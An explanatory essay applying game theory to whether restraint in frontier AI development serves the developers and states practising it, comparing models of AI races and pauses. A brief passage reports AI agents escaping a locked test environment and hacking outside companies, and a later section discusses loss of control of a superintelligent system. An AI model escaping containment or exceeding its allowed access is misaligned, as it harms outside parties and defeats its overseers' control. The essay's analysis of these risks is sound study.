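# Whether restraint in frontier AI development can be self-interested for the restrained parties

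## What it means for restraint to be in a developer's own interest

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier systems. The companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and the states behind them compete for wealth and military strength. Restraint means choosing to develop or deploy AI less, or more slowly, than one could. Its advocates usually present it as a duty to everyone else. A separate question is whether it can also serve the companies and states that practice it, judged by what they want (money, rank, power, survival). That question belongs largely to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

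In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, called for slower growth in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Yet Connor Martin observes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down alone without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. It is not obvious why each company must wait for the rest if slower development is good for it, or why it would ask for slower development if it is not.

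### Kinds of restraint

Capability restraint limits how capable the systems a developer builds may become, or how fast. In 2026, for example, OpenAI slowed its scaling and, for two weeks, stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it meant to release next while it hardened its research environments. Deployment restraint limits the release or use of systems that already exist. Anthropic, for instance, limited the release of its Mythos model because it thought the model posed cybersecurity threats, according to The Business Times article *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

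Restraint in deployment usually requires a company to give up less than restraint in development, because it can still use the withheld model in its own research and keep up with competitors. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, leaned toward deployment restraint when he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow but said companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Deployment restraint also protects against less, since withholding a product would not prevent an accident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

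Racing means developing at full speed and accepting more risk to get ahead or keep up. A moratorium temporarily halts all development of a stated kind. Pacing, which lies between the two, means advancing capability only as fast as safety work allows. Amodei asks for pacing, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable.

### Three claims about interest

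Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest," a remark that Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A sentence like that can mean any of three things:

- (a) Each party prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing.
- (b) Each party prefers to restrain if the others do.
- (c) Each party prefers to restrain whatever the others do.

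Altman's remark reads most naturally as (a). Anthropic came close to (b) in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic sorta calls for pause on AI development* quotes the pledge, which was that, with systems for checking in place, the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Hardly anyone in the industry asserts (c). Amodei accepts it only hypothetically, writing that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

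Claim (a) does not guarantee (b), though people infer (b) from (a) because (a) sounds sufficient. Claim (a) compares two situations that no single company can choose between, whereas (b) and (c) compare two choices that a company has. Claim (c) entails (b), since "whatever the others do" includes restraint, but otherwise none of the three guarantees another.

All three also leave out everyone who is not a party. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may profit while their customers lose, which is why such agreements raise antitrust concerns. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Delay can also harm outsiders. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a March 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, notes that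 about 60 million people die each year, and that safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might prevent many such deaths. He still thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worth it if the world could coordinate well. Conversely, restraint that spares the world a catastrophe may still leave the company that gives up the profits worse off.

### Four games

A party's best response is the choice that leaves it best off given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each party's choice is a best response to the others', so no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The result may still not be good for any of them.

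*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) describes three small games that share one set of rules. Two sides each own ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and if only one side builds, it takes the other's ten. In the tables below, your result comes first and your rival's second.

With no risk of disaster, Grace's rules give an arms race, which is a **prisoner's dilemma**:

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
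|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| You build | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Building earns you 9 instead of 0 if the rival restrains, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival builds. You therefore build either way. The rival reasons identically, so you both finish at −1 when you could both have had 0. Claim (a) holds here, but (b) and (c) fail. A promise to restrain means little in this game unless something outside the game, such as a penalty, changes the payoffs.

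Now suppose that any building at all, by one side or both, carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything both sides own. That produces a **stag hunt**, named for hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone:

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| You build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Building alone now averages −1, because half the time you gain 9 and half the time you lose your ten units plus the cost of building. So you restrain if the rival restrains. If the rival builds, you build too, because −6 is better than −10. Claims (a) and (b) hold and (c) fails. The game has two equilibria, and to reach the better one, each side needs only confidence that the other will restrain.

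Raise the chance of destruction to certainty and the result is what game theorists call **harmony**:

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| You build | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

If a rival builds, a developer loses everything whether or not it builds too, and building would add one more unit to its loss. The rival's decision therefore gives the developer no reason to build. Grace compares this situation to the way everyone in the world avoids eating sand. People don't need a treaty for that because they understand what eating sand would do to them.

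Her three games do not include **deadlock**, in which both sides prefer the race, but a small change to the arms race yields it. Take the danger away again and let building bring each builder five extra units, whoever wins:

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 0, 0 | −10, +14 |
| You build | +14, −10 | +4, +4 |

Every claim fails, including (a), and no bargain is possible because neither side wants what it would deliver. President Donald Trump's answer to Amodei, that "whoever wins AI wins," sounds like the view of a player in this position. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* sets it beside the Chinese response, which is harder to classify. The state-run Global Times objected that the proposal would preserve American dominance, but a government can reject those terms and still prefer some other form of mutual restraint to the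 race.

Under Grace's rules, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, a stag hunt between 45 and 90 percent, and a harmony game above 90 percent. Grace says she invented the stakes, so these percentages apply only to her example. The order of the games matters more, because it means the case for restraint depends less on agreements as the danger grows.

This makes some familiar arguments weaker than they sound. The US Treasury secretary, quoted by Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), said that America cannot pause because China won't. That may be right, but racing is the best response to a racing rival in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. To know which game America is in, we would need to know what it would do if China did pause.

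### Carlsmith's example

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing for himself, thinks people apply the prisoner's dilemma too quickly. In his example, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence. If you build it and the rival does not, you expect a 50 percent chance of human extinction and a 50 percent chance of a world order in which you hold power. If the rival builds it first, you expect a 60 percent chance of extinction and a 40 percent chance of a world order in which the rival holds power. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10 percent, and the order that follows has a value between those of the other two.

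If your rival will rush, your best choice is to rush too, because coming first lowers the risk of extinction and leads to a better world for you if people survive. If your rival will hold back, your best choice is to hold back too, because rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent and gains you only a better position if people survive. Your best choice therefore depends on what your rival does, even if your beliefs about the technology stay the same.

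Carlsmith leaves the outcomes without exact values, but adding some shows how much the better position would have to be worth. Let extinction count as 0, an order under you as 1 and an order under the rival as 0.5, with the order after mutual restraint midway at 0.75. If both rush, let each have an even chance of coming first. The table gives the expected value to you:

| | Rival restrains | Rival rushes |
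|---|---|---|
| You restrain | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. A rival with mirror-image beliefs faces the same numbers. Both countries can easily believe they are the safer builder, though at most one can be right. Restraint is the better bet for a country that thinks its rival is more than about 46 percent likely to restrain. That lends some support to Carlsmith's warning that predictions of bad faith can fulfill themselves, because a government that announces its rival will surely defect pushes the rival's own estimate of the chance that the government will restrain below that threshold.

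Restraint can remain the best response to restraint even if you think badly of the rival. On these assumptions, it stops being the best response only if you value an order under the rival less than a ninth as much as an order under you. Below that point, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In an interview that NDTV reports in *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Amodei worries that going too slowly would leave "the wrong people" in charge, which is a reason to take the possibility of a prisoner's dilemma seriously.

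The argument depends much more on the 10 percent figure, which assumes that the time gained makes AI safer. If slowing down postponed the same 50 percent risk, mutual restraint would be worth 0.375 and you would do better to rush. With the values above, (b) holds only if restraint brings the eventual risk below a third. For a related reason, Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, but makes sense now that researchers can.

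Carlsmith also describes a case in which slowing down is the only equilibrium. It can arise when your rushing adds to the danger from the rival's. Suppose that when both rush, both systems get built and their failures are independent. Humanity then survives only if neither fails, a chance of 0.5 times 0.4, or 20 percent. Against a rushing rival, rushing is now worth 0.15 to you and restraint 0.20, so even (c) holds. Whether restraint is in your interest therefore depends heavily on whether a second reckless project adds to the danger or only changes which project might cause it.

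None of this helps with a player who does not believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that such a player may rush whatever the others do and may not even want a regime in which everyone slows. That player sees the game as deadlock, whether or not the danger is real. Restraint can thus be in a party's interest without the party knowing it, and evidence about the danger may then do more to bring about restraint than any treaty text.

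### Restraint alone and restraint together

Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which one actor can practice without anyone's cooperation, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of dealings with each other or with an outside authority such as a regulator.

One form of individual restraint is what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, in which a developer far enough ahead uses its advantage to work on safety and resumes before anyone passes it. The developer sacrifices little of its position, but it gains only as much time as its lead allows, which may be very little in a close race. The other form is dropping out, which means slowing or stopping even if the developer falls behind. Some of the reasons Carlsmith lists for dropping out are moral, such as refusing to be the one who destroys humanity even if someone else will do it anyway. A developer that drops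 out can keep producing safety research for everyone, but those who stay in the race still pose the risk it wanted to avoid. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, described this bind in a post that the Associated Press quotes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). He wrote that safety researchers feel if their companies stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

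Companies do sometimes slow alone, so the claim that none can is too strong. OpenAI paused for two weeks, and Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company would withhold further scaling on its own as needed, though he thought broader interventions were necessary. A more defensible claim is that no company expects to slow alone by enough, or for long enough, to make the race safe.

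Grace offers an example in which one side should restrain itself even against a rival who puts everything into speed. In it, unaligned AI (AI whose goals its makers have failed to secure) has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, plus a 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Committing fully to safety cuts your chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero, but the rival gets half the value of your safety work. The best policy in her model is to put everything into safety and lose, because a fairly safe victory for the rival is worth more to you than an unsafe one of your own. She calls her models flawed, and the result depends heavily on the rival using the research.

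Collective restraint addresses the problem of developers who keep racing while others hold back, but someone has to organize it. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this within a country than between countries. A national government can already regulate all the companies on its territory, and part of its ordinary job is to solve coordination problems that private firms will not. No authority can do the same for the United States and China, and he doubts that creating one would be wise, even if it made AI safer, because it would need so much power.

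## One-shot models and how large the danger must be

Restraint between the United States and China can therefore last only if each government prefers it to racing, which depends on how the danger compares with the prize. Grace illustrated this using games with invented stakes, and other researchers have tried to work out how large the danger must be for restraint to be the better choice. They mostly use one-shot models, in which each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and receives the resulting payoff. Real rivals can watch and respond to each other for years, but one-shot models show most clearly the benefits of racing that restraint has to outweigh.

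### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that several later ones draw on. In it, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

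A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity," which ranges from 0, if the team does not care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability is high, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

The table gives the risk of disaster in equilibrium when the maximum capability is 2, worked out from their formulas.

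| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, having more teams or more enmity between them raises the risk of disaster, as one would expect, but so does knowledge of each other's capabilities, which is more surprising. When all teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader has to reduce its safety level until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

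In all three information cases, the most capable team still wins because every team cuts corners together. Since the lost safety doesn't change who wins, this is good support for claim (a) in the earlier list, that the parties prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. But it doesn't show whether any team should stop, because the model doesn't include stopping as a choice. Some team always builds the AI, and a disaster is never worse for a team than the victory of a rival it hates.

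Two of these results look different in later work. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and 99 percent when it is 10. In this model, when capabilities are public, rivals who find they are far apart compete less, and rivals who find they are close cut safety sharply. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy.

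The effect of the number of competitors is less settled. Even in the original model, extra teams can lower the risk slightly when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a crowded field seldom has a weak winner. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025) uses a different model, in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but further ones make the players less reckless. All players end up at the same level of activity, and the most reckless one alone determines whether a given level is an equilibrium. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn 2026), however, splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms raises the risk. Whether fewer labs would be safer therefore depends on the model's assumptions.

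### The simplest threshold

To ask whether anyone should stop, we need a model in which stopping is possible. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, uses about the simplest one there is. Let a world in which both sides pause be worth 0. Winning the race is worth W, disaster costs D, and the first system anyone builds leads to disaster with probability p. If your rival pauses and you race, you can expect

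(1 − p)W − pD.

Racing against a rival who has paused beats pausing when p < W/(W + D), where p is the chance of disaster, W is how good victory would be, and D is how bad disaster would be. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, pausing becomes the better choice once the chance of disaster passes 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it, where claim (b), that each party prefers to restrain if the others do, becomes true.

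The cost of losing to the rival, which is the usual reason given for racing, does not appear in the formula because a rival who has paused cannot win. But the worse losing would be, the more confident you must be that your rival will pause before you do the same. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good and its chance is 20 percent. If losing is as bad as winning is good, pausing is the better bet once you think your rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad as that, the threshold rises to 71 percent.

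Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at any level of danger short of certain disaster. If the rival is going to build anyway, disaster has probability p whether or not you race, so the term pD cancels when you compare the two choices. Racing still gains you a half chance of winning, multiplied by the chance that disaster is avoided, and this gain is positive whenever p is below 1.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of the disaster has no bearing on the choice between waiting and deploying, because the same risk appears in every player's payoff and so cancels out. That is right for a player whose rival will deploy regardless, but not for one whose rival will wait if it waits, since then the risk appears only in the payoff from deploying. The argument shows that fear of disaster cannot by itself get two players out of a race they are already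 in, but it leaves open whether fear can keep them from starting one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find the same trap among firms. Each firm can expect to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important work), only up to a critical number of competitors. Beyond that number, the firms still race even though AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that achieves it. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe reaches a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Executives who warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the race may therefore be sincere in both.

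In the same model, firms can also slow down without all agreeing to at once. If one firm can convincingly commit to putting more into safety and less into speed, its competitors' best response is to slow down as well, and sometimes all of them, including the first firm, end up better off. Restraint by one firm is then self-interested because it changes what the others do. But the commitment has to be believable, because rivals have no reason to slow down if the firm merely announces its caution and could drop it next month.

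### A race that someone must win

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, instead assumes that AGI is certain to arrive and that exactly one of two countries will develop it first. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. The first country receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, c.

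Everything then turns on one comparison. Accelerating against a country at the baseline pace gains you (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra chance of coming first times the winner's advantage. It costs you c. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. Your own expected payoffs are these:

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| You stay at baseline | 6 | 4.4 − c |
| You accelerate | 7.6 − c | 6 − c |

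Against a restrained rival, accelerating gains you 1.6 minus c. If c is 1, you get 6.6 by accelerating and 6 by staying put, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 2, accelerating gets you only 5.6, and the game is a stag hunt. In the right-hand column, where the rival accelerates, c appears in both rows and cancels, so accelerating is better by 1.6 however large the disaster. You can read c as the chance of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the chance were 10 percent, the loss would have to exceed 16, twice the whole winner's advantage, for restraint to be a best response to restraint.

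Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. This deserves more attention because it changes the game. Suppose each accelerating country adds its own c, so two of them lower everyone's payoff by 2c. Against an accelerating rival, you now get 6 − 2c by accelerating and 4.4 − c by holding back, so accelerating is better only if c is below 1.6, the same threshold as in the left-hand column. The game is then no longer a stag hunt, because both countries accelerate below 1.6 and hold back above it, whatever either believes about the other.

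Something similar happens to the simple threshold if both racers' systems get built and fail independently, as in the variant of Carlsmith's example. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma still ends when each system has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster. The stag hunt now ends at about 11 percent, and above that each side does better to pause even if the other races.

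Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the loser's carelessness can also contribute to a disaster, and they find that this makes the race more dangerous. The more the loser's safety counts relative to the winner's, the more safety becomes a public good that each state would rather have the other provide. The two results are compatible because they concern different choices. The states in this model are all in the race and decide how careful to be, while a country that can stay out altogether removes a whole source of danger by doing so.

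### Equal rivals, leaders and laggards

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines the logic of the earlier models with a choice between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control. Pausing removes that risk from the state's own system but makes the state less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and loss of control does harm C, which can be greater than 1. The model also includes the capability gap between the states and an "uncertainty" parameter that makes the result of the race less predictable.

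If the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything (so losing is worth 0), and uncertainty is 0.1, their formulas give these chances.

| | You win safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| You race, rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| You pause, rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises your chance of safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 12.3 points. Racing is worthwhile as long as the loss from disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of the prize. If the rival races, pausing lowers your chance of safe victory by 24.3 points and the chance of disaster by only 2.7 points, since the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing is then worthwhile only if the loss from disaster is more than about 8.9 times the value of the prize.

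There are generally four such thresholds, because each state has one for a rival that pauses and another for a rival that races. When the states are equal, the four reduce to two. Below 1.6, both sides race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust. Above 8.9, each side pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

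These figures change considerably with the other settings. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed helps less when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent from surveys of experts. With 5 percent, the game would be a stag hunt from 2.9 to 5.2, a narrower range, because in their model giving up less safety also gains less speed.

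Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty in their model as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but their equations do not represent that doubt. The two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always succeeds. Raising the uncertainty therefore plays the same role as lowering decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Serious doubt that superintelligence can be built might well weaken the case for racing, but modelling it would require another outcome in which nobody wins.

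The fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is ahead. With a capability gap of 0.2 and the other settings unchanged, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both states pause. It can raise that to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless the harm from disaster is more than about 3.6 times the value of the prize. The leader would win an all-out race 88 percent of the time, but with a 15 percent chance of disaster. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to under 6 percent because the leader's carefully built system is usually finished first. Pausing alone is the leader's best choice once the harm from disaster is more than about 1.4 times the value of the prize.

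So when the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses, the laggard races, and neither wants to change. Unlike the company that fears being a fool for slowing alone, this leader pauses in its own interest, even though it knows its rival will exploit the pause. It would still like an agreement, because it would be better off if the laggard paused too, but the laggard would need an inducement.

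When the cost is above 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard has no reason to race against a leader who has paused. Both therefore pause without needing to trust each other. Equal rivals cannot count on this outcome until the cost reaches 8.9. A clear lead makes mutual restraint easier in this model, which fits badly with the common advice that rivals should negotiate once they are level.

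Laggards may not behave like this. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. In this model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This result is about deployment, and the incentives in development may differ. A state that is behind may gain little by using an inferior and dangerous system early, but cutting corners in development could put it in the lead. If so, a leader can expect a laggard to accept limits on deployment more readily than limits on capabilities.

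A moratorium is stable when pausing has at least as high an expected payoff as racing, even if racing's payoff is still positive. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, simplifies its result a little too much when it attributes this stability to the expected payoff of racing turning negative. At the threshold of 1.6, racing against a paused rival is still worth 0.5, the same as pausing. Against a racing rival, the payoff of racing falls below zero when the loss from disaster reaches about 2.8, yet both sides can remain stuck in the race until the loss reaches 8.9, because pausing alone would be even worse.

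### Whether a prize worth racing for makes the race ruinous

Nobody has the numbers needed to calculate any of these thresholds. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to do without them by identifying two premises that someone who wants the United States to race must accept. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage that would defeat even nuclear deterrence. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper accepts both premises for the sake of argument and derives three dangers from them.

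If the winner can disarm everyone else, a rival that sees itself losing has reason to start a war by attacking data centers and chip factories before the project is finished. A state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand what the winner would gain, did not notice the project, or thought they might win. But states race because they expect their rivals to understand this, and rivals are unlikely to miss a project so large. If rivals think they might win, the race is too close to leave time for safety.

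The next danger is loss of control, since a system able to overpower the armies of the great powers could also overpower its makers. It would also have to improve so quickly that other states couldn't catch up before the advantage became decisive, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Finally, whoever controlled such a system could dominate the country that built it, so a victory meant to protect liberal democracy might end it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt.

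The three dangers are good reasons to think that a race would go badly for everyone in it, but a race can also go badly for everyone in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each state must prefer restraint when the other is restrained, and that depends on the premise about motives. A state that wants only to survive gains almost nothing by beating a rival that has stopped, so its W in the simple threshold is close to zero and almost any danger is enough to deter it. A state that wants supremacy for its own sake has a large W, so it does not follow that it would prefer restraint. Katzke and Futerman can fairly reply that advocates of racing present it as self-defense. But they also quote Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority," and it is not obvious that a government with that hope would give it up because China had stopped.

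The argument works only if a more powerful technology makes disaster more likely as well as worse. The technology presumably makes victory better too, and if W and D both double, W/(W + D) does not change. Rapid improvement is one reason the probability of disaster might rise, and I would put more weight on that than on the sheer power of the system. The danger of war also supports the argument, because a rival that has stopped its own project can still bomb yours. A state that races alone therefore faces this danger even if its leaders think that loss of control is science fiction.

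Katzke and Futerman also say that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because restraint is so much better than the race. Not all of their own numbers support this. In one example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. They acknowledge that building is then the rational choice. When the danger is this modest, restraint is rational only if the United States is more than 90 percent sure that China will hold back.

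Their payoff table suggests the opposite. As printed, a state that holds back against a racing rival gets 2 and the racer gets 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did. If those two numbers are swapped, the table does describe a trust dilemma, and restraint is the better choice for a state that is more than 11 percent sure its rival will also hold back. Most of governments' arguments about treaties involve levels of confidence between 11 and 90 percent.

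According to Roussel and colleagues, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the first premise, that winning gives a decisive advantage, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If the challenge succeeds, there is less reason to race, but the argument that the prize itself makes the race ruinous is also weaker. The case for restraint would then have to rest on evidence about the technology's dangers.

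### What comes after the pause

The models disagree about how bad a disaster must be to make restraint self-interested. Much of the disagreement comes from what they assume happens when both sides hold back. In the simple threshold model, nobody builds anything and the world stays as it is. In RAND's model, AGI still arrives by the baseline route, but without the shared cost. In the KU Leuven model, a mutual "moratorium" ends with one of the two states winning the race safely, so it is closer to pacing than to a halt.

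The next table shows what happens if holding back means no advanced AI at all, worth 0 to both sides, with everything else unchanged.

| Model | Cost of disaster at which racing against a restrained rival stops paying | The same, if mutual restraint means no advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues, with the numbers above | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals | 1.6 | 5.7 |
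| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, at a 15 percent danger | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The RAND row uses a different scale, so it cannot be compared with the others. The last two rows can be compared because both measure disaster against the value of a win, and the gap between them closes completely. Restraint looked easier for the states in the KU Leuven model than for those in the philosopher's model because the KU Leuven states expected restraint to give them superintelligence.

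The correction can also lower the danger needed to make restraint worthwhile. Suppose that in the simple model a mutual pause leads to safe AI later, worth half a victory to each side. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, racing stops being the better choice at a 5 percent chance of disaster instead of 10 percent. A temporary pause is much easier to sustain than a permanent ban, provided the players believe safe AI will follow.

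The parties may not believe that restraint makes AI safer, and the models make favorable assumptions on this point. Roussel and colleagues assume that the careful winner faces no risk. If it still faced a 5 percent risk, and racing brought the same advantage in speed, the first threshold for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to 2.7. In the simple model, if AI built after the pause still carries a 10 percent danger, today's danger must exceed 14.5 percent for restraint to be the best response to restraint. A player who thinks the danger is 12 percent now and will be 10 percent after the pause should therefore race, even though it agrees that waiting makes AI safer. It needs a larger reduction because waiting also trades a sure lead for a share.

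## Models of a race over time and when pacing can last

One-shot models leave out the most common reason for keeping an agreement, which is that if you break it, the other side will too. A developer that will compete with its rivals again has to weigh the immediate gain from speeding up against the race that will follow.

### How repetition sustains restraint

If the payoffs in Grace's arms race, the game with no danger in it, arrive every year, two sides that restrain each get 0 a year. If you build while your rival restrains, you get 9 this year, but your rival builds from then on and you both get −1 every year after that. Breaking restraint leaves you better off only if you expect fewer than nine further years. Restraint is therefore your best choice if the chance of another year is always at least 90 percent. Game theorists call the threat to race forever after any breach a grim trigger.

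Pacing can last only if the sides don't know when the race will end. Suppose both know that year ten is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in year ten, so both build then. Since both will build in year ten anyway, nothing deters a breach in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Researchers who simulate such races keep the ending uncertain for this reason. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where AI models act as rival AI companies, the race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so no player can save a breach for the last round.

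In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint can be an equilibrium if players don't know which round will be the last and care enough about the future. This result, the folk theorem, shows only that restraint is possible, since racing in every round is also an equilibrium. It also assumes that there is always likely to be a later round in which to punish a breach, but the first country to build AGI may leave its rival no chance to respond.

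### A race that can end in any round

Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to repeated rounds. The two countries choose their pace in each round, and AGI arrives in that round with probability q. If it arrives, the game ends with the one-shot payoffs (A for first, B for second, less c if anyone accelerated). If it does not, the countries collect interim profits from ordinary AI progress and play again. Each country's interim profit is C if both stay at baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets F.

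Under a grim trigger, restraint holds if

c + ((1 − q)/q)(C − D) > q(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − q)(F − D),

where x is the slower country's chance of coming first. The left side is the cost of a breach. Both countries will now accelerate until AGI arrives, so the shared cost becomes certain, and they lose C − D in each of the (1 − q)/q rounds they can expect before then. The right side is the gain. A head start helps only if AGI arrives in the very round of the breach, because the rival accelerates in the next one. The extra profit from accelerating alone also lasts one round.

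With the earlier numbers, the head start is worth 1.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, c is 1. If we assume for now that interim profits are the same at any pace, repetition sustains restraint when 1.6q is less than 1, that is, when the chance q of AGI arriving in the current round is below 62.5 percent.

Interim profits can reverse this. Suppose each country earns 1 per round when both go at the same pace, and a country that accelerates alone earns 2. Restraint then fails however distant AGI is. But if profits fall to 0.9 when both race, restraint holds whenever q is below about 29 percent. This small loss has such a large effect because it recurs every round until AGI arrives, while a country gains from accelerating alone only once.

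Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that fix their pace at the start and never change it. Restraint is then an equilibrium if (q/(1 − q)) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) is less than C − F. They conclude that a distant AGI makes restraint easier, but this is true only if restraint also has the higher payoff in the meantime, because a country that expects a long wait cares more about the profits along the way than about the danger at the end. For example, if c is 2, which makes the one-shot game a stag hunt, and accelerating alone earns just 0.1 more per round than mutual restraint, then restraint is stable only if q is above 20 percent.

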